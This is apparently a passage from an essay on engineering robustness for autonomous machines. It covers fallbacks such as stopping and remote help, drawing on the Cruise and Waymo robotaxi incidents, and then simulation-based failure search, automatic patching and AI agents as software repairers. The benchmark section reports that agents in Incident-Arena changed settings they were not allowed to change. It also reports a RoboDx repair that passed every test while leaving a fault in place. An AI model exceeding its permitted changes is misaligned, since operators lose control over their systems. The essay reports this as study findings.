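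Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the errors that the engineering consultancy Exponent identified. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. Yet a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and investigated before driving on.

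Another general mechanism limited the harm by stopping the car when it detected a slipping wheel, although the software never recognised that someone was under the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The wheel-slip response needed no information about pedestrians because it depended only on whether the wheels were turning in step with the car's movement.

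Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the part that detects collisions. It reported that a car with the update would have stayed still on October 2. Cruise defined the defect narrowly in the recall, giving the example of a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, so the update was a failure-specific repair to a general fallback. Cruise installed it on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on its paused driverless fleet before returning those cars to the road.

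Koopman recommends two more general rules. After any collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving, and it should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car. Either rule would also cover a trapped cyclist or a child hidden by a bumper. He suspects that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic had encouraged the company to make them pull over quickly, although the investigations don't establish this.

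Some Cruise staff had called the accident an "insane hypothetical". The company estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, that would be one every 5 to 50 weeks.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A car that waits for a person avoids the mistake that the Cruise car made, but only if someone answers. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a failure-specific rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross safely, and waited for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant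 advises the car but does not take control of it.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a fuller account of why they failed this time. Some signals had gone dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

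A modest rise in demand can cause a long delay. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue.

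A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. This again assumes independence, and the assumption failed for much the same reason as it did for the 27 programs. All the cars ran similar software and had trouble handling the same situation. Help usually arrived, but late, which Bagchi and colleagues would call a soft failure rather than a crash or a hang.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo retrieved the other cars manually. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, appears to confuse stops with cars when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

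The assumption that a stationary car is safe also failed. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff also had trouble getting help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and one caller waited 53 minutes.

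Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. That seems right for any single car, because waiting for an answer was cautious, but the problem came from hundreds of cars doing so together.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo described several changes in its filing and at a city hearing on March 2, 2026.

| Change | Specific or general |
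|---|---|
| Mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations | Failure-specific |
| Alert staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase | Specific trigger, but staff can respond in general ways, such as suspending service |
| Give the emergency hotline's dispatchers more training | General |
| Rank operational problems by urgency | General |

The first change should prevent much of the backlog in another power cut, but it would not help with a different event that confused many cars at once. Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

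The alert is more interesting because it monitors the fallback itself. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) observe in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* that robots' monitors compare behaviour with a model of what is normal but don't check the model's assumptions. Their example is a robot designed for flat ground that ends up on a slope. Waymo's fallback rested on the assumption that answers would come promptly, and the new alert warns staff early that they may not. As Waymo describes it, though, the alert counts only questions about dark signals. A general version would measure how long cars wait for an answer to any question.

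KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly to Waymo's software. This is another general measure, since it would keep cars away from a fire, a flood or a gas leak alike. At the hearing, Waymo's representative would not commit to it and could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. Waymo had told the state regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's rulemaking to address.

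In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waiting used up the battery, though it had seemed to be something a car could do until the road cleared. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported in August that the cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations that they had "no script to handle".

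On November 18, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo temporarily suspended its service. Marking blacked-out areas does not help with flooding. Suspending service is a general response that Waymo had also used during the power cut. It kept more cars from joining the jams, but people had to decide when to use it.

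### Are fallbacks too crude to count?

If a failure is a departure from correct service, then stopping is a failure, since a car stuck at a junction isn't transporting anyone. A critic could say that a fallback only replaces one failure with another.

The exchange is often worthwhile. New Horizons gave up 6 percent of its remaining observations, all of them minor, and was ready for the flyby even though no one had foreseen the overload. The wheel-slip response stopped the Cruise car without a diagnosis. Even a simple mechanism serves the purpose of general robustness if it limits harm from causes its designers never considered. The metacognitive loop and the hexapod's trial-and-error method can restore more of a machine's performance, but both need a fallback when they run out of options.

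The criticism is fair when designers treat a fallback as safe by definition. The Cruise car's second manoeuvre did harm only because the car moved before stopping, but in San Francisco in 2025, stopping itself delayed an ambulance. Deciding when to stop is also difficult. Gupta and colleagues argue that a robot needs a model of how risky each state outside its normal limits is, and that engineers rarely have one because they haven't tested most of those states. Human helpers also make mistakes. One remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that it could ignore a school bus.

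Designers can reduce these problems without predicting every fault. They can identify what each fallback assumes, check whether the assumption still holds, and prepare a second fallback for when it doesn't. A car that has waited two minutes for an answer might pull into a side street, unless it has just been in a collision. They could also test the whole fleet by simulating a thousand simultaneous requests for help, without specifying the cause.

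### Why fallbacks don't replace specific algorithms

Even if stopping and asking for help can deal with almost anything, algorithms for known failures are useful because they reduce how often a system needs these fallbacks. Each use takes time and work, which add up as failures become more numerous. If each car needs help once every ten hours, a fleet of 100 cars makes ten requests an hour, while a fleet of 3,000 makes 300. An algorithm that handles the most common half of these cases halves the number of requests and leaves the assistants more time for cases that nobody has seen before.

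Some failures also leave no time to stop and ask for help, such as the loss of a rotor on a quadrotor or a computer fault during the Pluto flyby, so engineers had to prepare for each one specifically.

The power cut shows how much the general response, calling remote assistants, depended on the specific one, treating a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than three-quarters of those crossings without a long wait. The four-way-stop rule, sometimes with a quick confirmation, handled most of the crossings, and the remote assistants still couldn't keep up with the rest.

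## When software writes the fix after a new failure

Engineers wrote the four-way-stop rule, the satellite command check and nearly every other failure-specific algorithm described so far. But the argument for replacing general mechanisms with such algorithms also applies when software writes them. A program that can find a failure, work out its cause and write an algorithm for it uses a general process to produce specific algorithms.

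A program that repairs faults its designers never considered is itself a general robustness mechanism, so a system that relies on it in place of all others still has one. That resolves part of the dispute. But the program is slow and often can't start until a failure has occurred, so there is still disagreement about what protects the machine until the new algorithm is ready. One answer is to look for failures before deployment, when they do no harm.

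### Searching a simulator for failures

The search method in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) divides a simulation's inputs into two sets of numbers. The design, *x*, is what engineers control, such as the planned paths of a group of drones, and the conditions, *y*, are what they don't, such as the wind. The simulator gives each combination a score, *J*(*x*, *y*), which is high when the system fails. Engineers also supply *p*(*y*), their estimate of how likely each set of conditions is, and a similar function for designs.

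The method draws conditions with a probability proportional to:

*p*(*y*) × exp(*J*(*x*, *y*))

This favours failures that are both plausible and severe. Suppose a steady breeze has a probability of 0.2 and a cost of 1, while a violent gust has a probability of 0.01 and a cost of 5. Their weights are about 0.54 and 1.48, so the search visits the gust nearly three times as often, although the breeze is 20 times as likely. To choose designs, the method reverses the sign of the cost and averages it over the failures found so far. It then alternates between the two tasks:

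1. It draws five or ten designs and as many sets of conditions.
2. It adjusts the designs to lower their cost under those conditions.
3. It adjusts the conditions to make the best design fail.
4. It repeats the last two steps, for 10 to 100 rounds in the experiments.

Each adjustment follows the gradient of the cost function but adds a random step. The randomness helps the search leave one kind of failure and find another, whereas plain gradient descent tends to stay near the first one it reaches.

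| Test system | What the method could change | What could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search team of 6 or 12 robots | The searchers' routes | Routes that let hiding robots escape detection |
| Formation of 5 or 10 drones | Flight paths | Wind and weak radio links |
| Power grid with 14 or 57 nodes | Generator settings and loads | Transmission-line outages |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | About 1,800 controller settings | The aircraft's initial height, angles and rotation |
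| Robot arm pushing an object aside | About 1,200 planner settings | Unknown weight, friction and measurement errors |

Dawson and Fan tested the finished designs for the first three systems on 100,000 random sets of conditions. For the drones and the power grid, two older methods produced designs that survived every failure they had predicted, but the random tests exposed many more failures. Only the sampling method accurately predicted the worst cases. Its power-grid designs cost more to run in good conditions but were much less likely to fail badly. Following the slope often cut the number of rounds by more than half, although calculating it typically made a run two to three times slower.

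Some repairs also worked on real machines. One robot arm had knocked over a bottle. After the search adjusted its planner, the arm pushed the bottle aside safely, even though the simulator was very simple.

The method produces a single design adjusted to cope with several predicted failures at once. This design has no trigger and needs no diagnosis during operation, so automated search doesn't necessarily add to a stock of failure-specific algorithms. Designers no longer have to list every failure, but they still have to model the causes, because Dawson and Fan acknowledge that the search can find only failures that the simulator models. For example, an uneven table might catch the edge of an object and tip it over, but the search can't find this failure because their simulated table is perfectly flat.

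### Learning a patch from failed runs

A repair program that works after deployment can use the real failure as evidence. ClearView, which Perkins, Kim and colleagues presented in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (2009), patched Windows programs while they were running, without their source code:

1. Learn: it observed normal runs and recorded invariants, conditions that held every time, such as "this length is at least 1".
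2. Block: its monitors shut the program down if it wrote outside its allotted memory or jumped to code it should not run.
3. Compare: when the same failure recurred, it checked which nearby invariants had been true in normal runs but were now false.
4. Patch: it wrote patches that made a broken invariant true again, for example by changing a negative length to 1.
5. Evaluate: it installed the most promising patch and replaced it if the program still failed or crashed.

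In February 2008, a security company working for DARPA attacked a group of computers where ClearView was protecting the Firefox browser. The company's eleven engineers had ClearView's source code and used ten exploits. The monitors blocked every attack, and ClearView found working patches for seven of the exploits. It later patched two more, after the researchers changed a setting for one and gave it more examples of normal behaviour for the other. Patching the tenth would have required an invariant about the sum of several lengths, which ClearView couldn't express.

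An exploit had to run at least four times before ClearView had a working patch: once to detect the failure, twice to compare invariants and once to try the patch. This took 4.9 minutes on average, while Perkins and colleagues put the average for human maintainers at 28 days. The human figure includes distributing the fix. The attackers also repeated each exploit as soon as ClearView was ready, so the gap would be smaller for a failure that recurred once a week. Some candidate patches crashed the browser, but ClearView discarded them. The attackers found no legitimate page that the final version displayed incorrectly.

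The automatic repairs depended on the general monitors, which blocked the early attacks by shutting down the browser while ClearView generated a patch. But each shutdown interrupted whatever the user was doing, and running all the monitors made pages take three times as long to load. The monitors could also detect only two kinds of illegal behaviour, though they could detect them whatever the cause.

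Monperrus (2018) argues in *Software that Learns from its Own Failures* that restoring invariants on processor registers is too limited, because real recoveries involve much more. He objects to hard-coded recovery in general. Hadoop, which stores data across many computers, has 9,888 blocks of error-handling code, and programmers had to foresee the conditions for each. He proposes software that compares failures across machines, searches for its own ways to recover, and tests them by deliberately causing failures during normal use. A failure could then first occur under controlled conditions, but only if the software can inject it. Monperrus concedes that nobody knows whether the benefits would outweigh the harm to users.

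### A robot that meets mud

Lyons and Zahra (2020) apply automatic patching to robots in *Using Taint Analysis and Reinforcement Learning (TARL) to Repair Autonomous Robot Software*. Their example robot shuttles between two places and must arrive within a time limit. Its program sets the speed to five times the remaining distance. The robot has a terrain sensor, but the program ignores it because the designers assumed the ground wouldn't matter. After deployment, mud slows the robot and it sometimes arrives late.

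Taint analysis, a computer security technique that traces data through a program, identifies every line that carries a position reading towards the motors. Reinforcement learning then estimates how much future success to expect at each of those lines, for each position and type of ground. The software makes these estimates once in the designers' simulation and again after deployment, then looks for the line where the two estimates differ most. In the example, this was the line that sets the speed.

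The software repairs that line by trying other values in place of five, but only at the positions and on the type of ground where performance fell. It keeps whichever value works best. The result is a failure-specific algorithm with its own trigger and response, although nobody gave the software any information about mud. The test of success is the general part, because it depends only on arriving on time.

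The repaired program recovered the robot's original performance, but only in a small simulated study. The method changed one number in one line, and the robot happened to have a sensor that could detect mud. While the software was trying out values, the robot performed worse than it had before encountering mud. Some late arrivals during the search are usually acceptable for a delivery robot, but a car that experimented with its braking distance in the same way could crash.

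### AI agents as repairers

AI agents (language models that can use tools) make much larger changes than ClearView could. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) planted faults in the navigation software of a simulated robot and asked agents to repair them. A repair passed only if the robot drove correctly in 21 missions the agent had never seen and the repair met other hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 98 of 100 tasks. It also repaired 88 of 97 real bugs from three open-source robotics projects, though it may have seen some of the published fixes in training.

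A repair could pass every test and still leave a fault in the software. In one task, the first fault made the robot steer back to its route too weakly, and the second removed a speed cap that slowed it in turns. The robot failed six missions with only the weak steering, none with only the missing cap, and 16 with both. Opus repaired the steering but didn't restore the cap, and its repair passed every test. Without the cap, the robot would be more vulnerable if something else weakened its steering.

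Across the 50 two-fault tasks in Dan's main analysis, Opus produced 49 passing repairs, but only 17 of them removed both faults. This is partly because the agents were instructed to make minimal fixes, and more than half of the leftover faults were settings whose correct values the documentation didn't give.

*SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repair under a deadline in simulated constellations of 16 to 64 satellites, with half of the programs on board faulty. Agents on the ground had ten minutes to write repairs and send them up through one gateway satellite during brief periods of radio contact. The table separates constellations by whether the gateway program worked at the start.

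| Method | Restored with a working gateway (of 112) | Restored with a failed gateway (of 112) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart faulty programs | 18 | 0 |
| Choose a restart or saved configuration from an event table | 36 | 0 |
| RepairAgent, the best of four existing agent methods | 98 | 26 |
| SatMend | 112 | 80 |

When the gateway was working, the event table, a set of failure-specific rules, fixed all 36 faults that a restart or a saved configuration could fix. But it couldn't rewrite faulty code, and it couldn't reach the other satellites when the gateway failed. SatMend could handle both problems, partly because a separate program on each satellite installed the updates, so a fault in the gateway's main program didn't prevent that program from being repaired. The 224 faulty programs were copies of only a few variants with known faults, so the result is better evidence of fast repair across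 a fleet than of the range of faults that agents can handle.

Agents were less successful on live business software. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave them an hour to repair each of 20 broken systems while simulated customers kept using them. The best configuration succeeded 64.3 percent of the time. Agents typically took their first correct action within about three minutes, but of the 1,638 attempts that completed every step of the reference solution, only 59 percent passed. Some agents stopped before the system had recovered, and others made a further change that spoiled the repair.

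Overlapping faults were harder still. *SRE-Marathon*, by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), introduced about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at a time, and removed each one after 4 to 12 minutes. The best method, which combined fixed rules with a language model, scored 41.3 out of 100. Hand-written rules alone came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults before the test removed them. Tian and colleagues used two fairly cheap models and chose an extreme workload, so stronger agents under a typical workload would probably do better. For comparison, they cite a success rate of 78.5 percent on an earlier test that introduced one fault at a time.

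### Why fast repair cannot prevent the first event

Even a perfect repairer has to wait for a failure that nobody found in advance. Suppose 3,000 cars run continuously with the same software, and a shared fault causes a failure once in every 100,000 vehicle-hours on average. The fleet drives 72,000 vehicle-hours a day, so the first failure should occur after about 33 hours. If *λ* is the failure rate per vehicle-hour, *n* is the number of cars and *τ* is the time from the first failure to a finished repair, the expected number of further failures is:

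*N* = *λnτ*

| Repair time | Expected further failures | Chance of at least one more | Expected total, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21.6 | almost 100% | 22.6 |
| 7 days | 5.04 | 99% | 6.04 |
| 1 day | 0.72 | 51% | 1.72 |
| 1 hour | 0.03 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 5 minutes | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 1.0025 |

Cutting the repair time from 30 days to one prevents about 21 failures, while cutting it further to five minutes prevents only about 0.7 more. No repair time can bring the total below one, so further improvement requires finding the fault before deployment or having a mechanism that limits the harm.

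Simulation might well find this fault if the simulator includes the trigger. Random driving would take about 300,000 simulated hours to have a 95 percent chance of encountering it, which 3,000 simulated cars could cover in 100 hours. A directed search could be faster.

Before it has a repair, a company can also restrict where or when its cars drive, as Waymo did with standing water and freeway construction zones. In that case, *τ* in the formula ends when the restriction takes effect, possibly days before anyone understands the cause.

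### Wrong diagnoses and harmful patches

The table assumes that the first repair works. Suppose instead that each repair has a probability *q* of removing the fault, and that engineers learn of a bad repair only when the failure happens again. The expected total becomes:

(1 + *λnτ*) / *q*

With a one-day repair that works half the time, the fleet can expect about 3.4 failures, compared with 22.6 for a 30-day repair that always works. A fast repair can therefore prevent more failures than a slow one even if it is much less reliable, as long as wrong repairs do no damage of their own.

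Wrong diagnoses are still common when agents can't read the code. In another part of *RoboDx*, agents took measurements of a faulty robot and then chose the cause from a list. Opus was right on 42 of 94 tasks, including only 10 of the 50 with two faults, although its instructions didn't mention that there could be two. Dan then gave four models identical measurements, and they named the right cause on 27 to 38 tasks. When the models also received the simulator's prediction for each possible cause, they were right on 89 to 94. An agent that repairs robots should therefore be able to simulate its hypotheses, much as Livingstone compared spacecraft readings with its models. This would help less if the simulator omitted the true cause.

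Wrong repairs can also do damage. In 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts in *Incident-Arena*, the agent changed a setting it was not allowed to change. In 782 attempts, including some of the same ones, the change did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. Fu and colleagues detected these problems by restarting systems, triggering faults again and checking that data and safeguards were intact. In *SRE-Marathon*, some methods left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. The hand-written rules increased disrupted traffic by 11 percent, and one agent increased it by about 50 percent.

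Careful testing reduces this risk but takes time. Suppose the company first installs a patch on 300 of its 3,000 cars and watches them for a day. Those cars drive a total of 7,200 hours, which gives a 95 percent chance of revealing a new fault that causes a failure at least once every 2,400 hours. If the patch adds a fault that causes a failure once every 10,000 hours, ten times the rate of the original fault, the trial has only about an even chance of revealing it. Meanwhile, the original fault will cause, on average, 0.65 more failures among the 2,700 unpatched cars.

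It takes longer to show that the patch has removed the original fault. The patched fleet would need to drive about 300,000 vehicle-hours without a recurrence, which takes the full 3,000 cars a little over four days. Replaying the recorded failure in simulation is much faster, but it tests only the circumstances the recording captured. Testing many variations of the failure would help show whether the patch fixed the cause or only that one case. An AI agent can write a patch in minutes, but much of this testing will still take days.

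### Combining general protection with specific repairs

These limits suggest a design in which general mechanisms limit the harm from the first event and specific algorithms take over later:

1. Search for failures in simulation, and change the design to prevent those it reveals.
2. Deploy with monitors for harmful effects and a fallback that works without a diagnosis.
3. After a new failure, record it and restrict the conditions in which the machines operate.
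4. Have engineers or agents write a failure-specific algorithm, then test it on the recorded failure, on variations of it and on normal operation.
5. Install the algorithm on a few machines first, with an easy way to remove it.
6. Keep the general mechanisms running, because the diagnosis may be wrong and the next failure may have a different cause.

ClearView implements much of this design. Its monitors stopped attacks from the first attempt, and its patches let the browser keep running during later attacks. Every computer in the group could receive a patch, including those that had never faced the attack. Cars would also need a way to install repairs that doesn't depend on the faulty software, like the one the satellites in *SatMend* had.

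Let *h* be the harm from one unprotected failure, *s* the chance that the search finds the fault before deployment, and *g* the share of harm that the general mechanism prevents. If the first repair works, the expected harm from the fault is:

*h* (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)(1 + *λnτ*)

For the fault in the fleet example, suppose *s* is 0.5, *g* is 0.8 and the repair takes a day. The expected harm is then 0.17*h*, compared with 1.72*h* for the repair alone. The calculation may be too optimistic because it treats the search and the monitor as independent. Engineers who leave something out of a simulator may also fail to monitor for it.

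### A fault that rarely recurs

If the fault caused a failure only once in 100 million vehicle-hours, the fleet would go nearly four years between failures, and even a 30-day repair would allow only about 0.02 more failures on average. Engineers would have time to test a patch properly before installing it. But confirming from driving alone that the patch had worked would take about 11 years without a failure.

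A single fault this rare hardly matters unless its effects are severe, but many such faults can together cause many failures, as in the earlier example with 10,000. If the cars' software contains 1,000 of them, the expected number of failures across the fleet in a year is about 263 without repairs, and still 231 if a perfect agent removes each fault the instant it first causes a failure.

In this case, nearly all the protection after deployment has to come from the general mechanism. Even without patches, a mechanism that prevented 80 percent of the harm would leave the equivalent of about 53 unprotected failures, far fewer than instant repair would leave. Repairs would be more useful if one patch could cover a family of related faults, but such a patch would be a more general mechanism.

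### A first event that is catastrophic

If a single failure could kill people, fast repair can't replace prevention. The last factor in the formula can't fall below one, so designers have to rely on the search and the general mechanism. The mechanism must also act before the harm occurs. ClearView's monitors did this by shutting down the browser, which stopped the attackers' code from running. A car that loses its steering at speed has no equally safe way to shut down, and recording its crash for a repair agent helps only other cars.

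The other cars may not have time to benefit from the fix either. The formula assumes that failures occur independently, but a shared trigger, such as a date the software mishandles, could make all 3,000 cars fail at once. Releasing new software to 30 cars first would limit the damage only if that date fell during the trial.

For failures this serious, designers therefore need protection that doesn't depend on having seen the fault before. A second steering system with separately written software could keep the car under control if the first one fails, although the two programs might share a mistake, as many of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. If neither a search nor a backup offers enough protection, the company can lower the cars' speed, keep a human driver in each one or delay the release.
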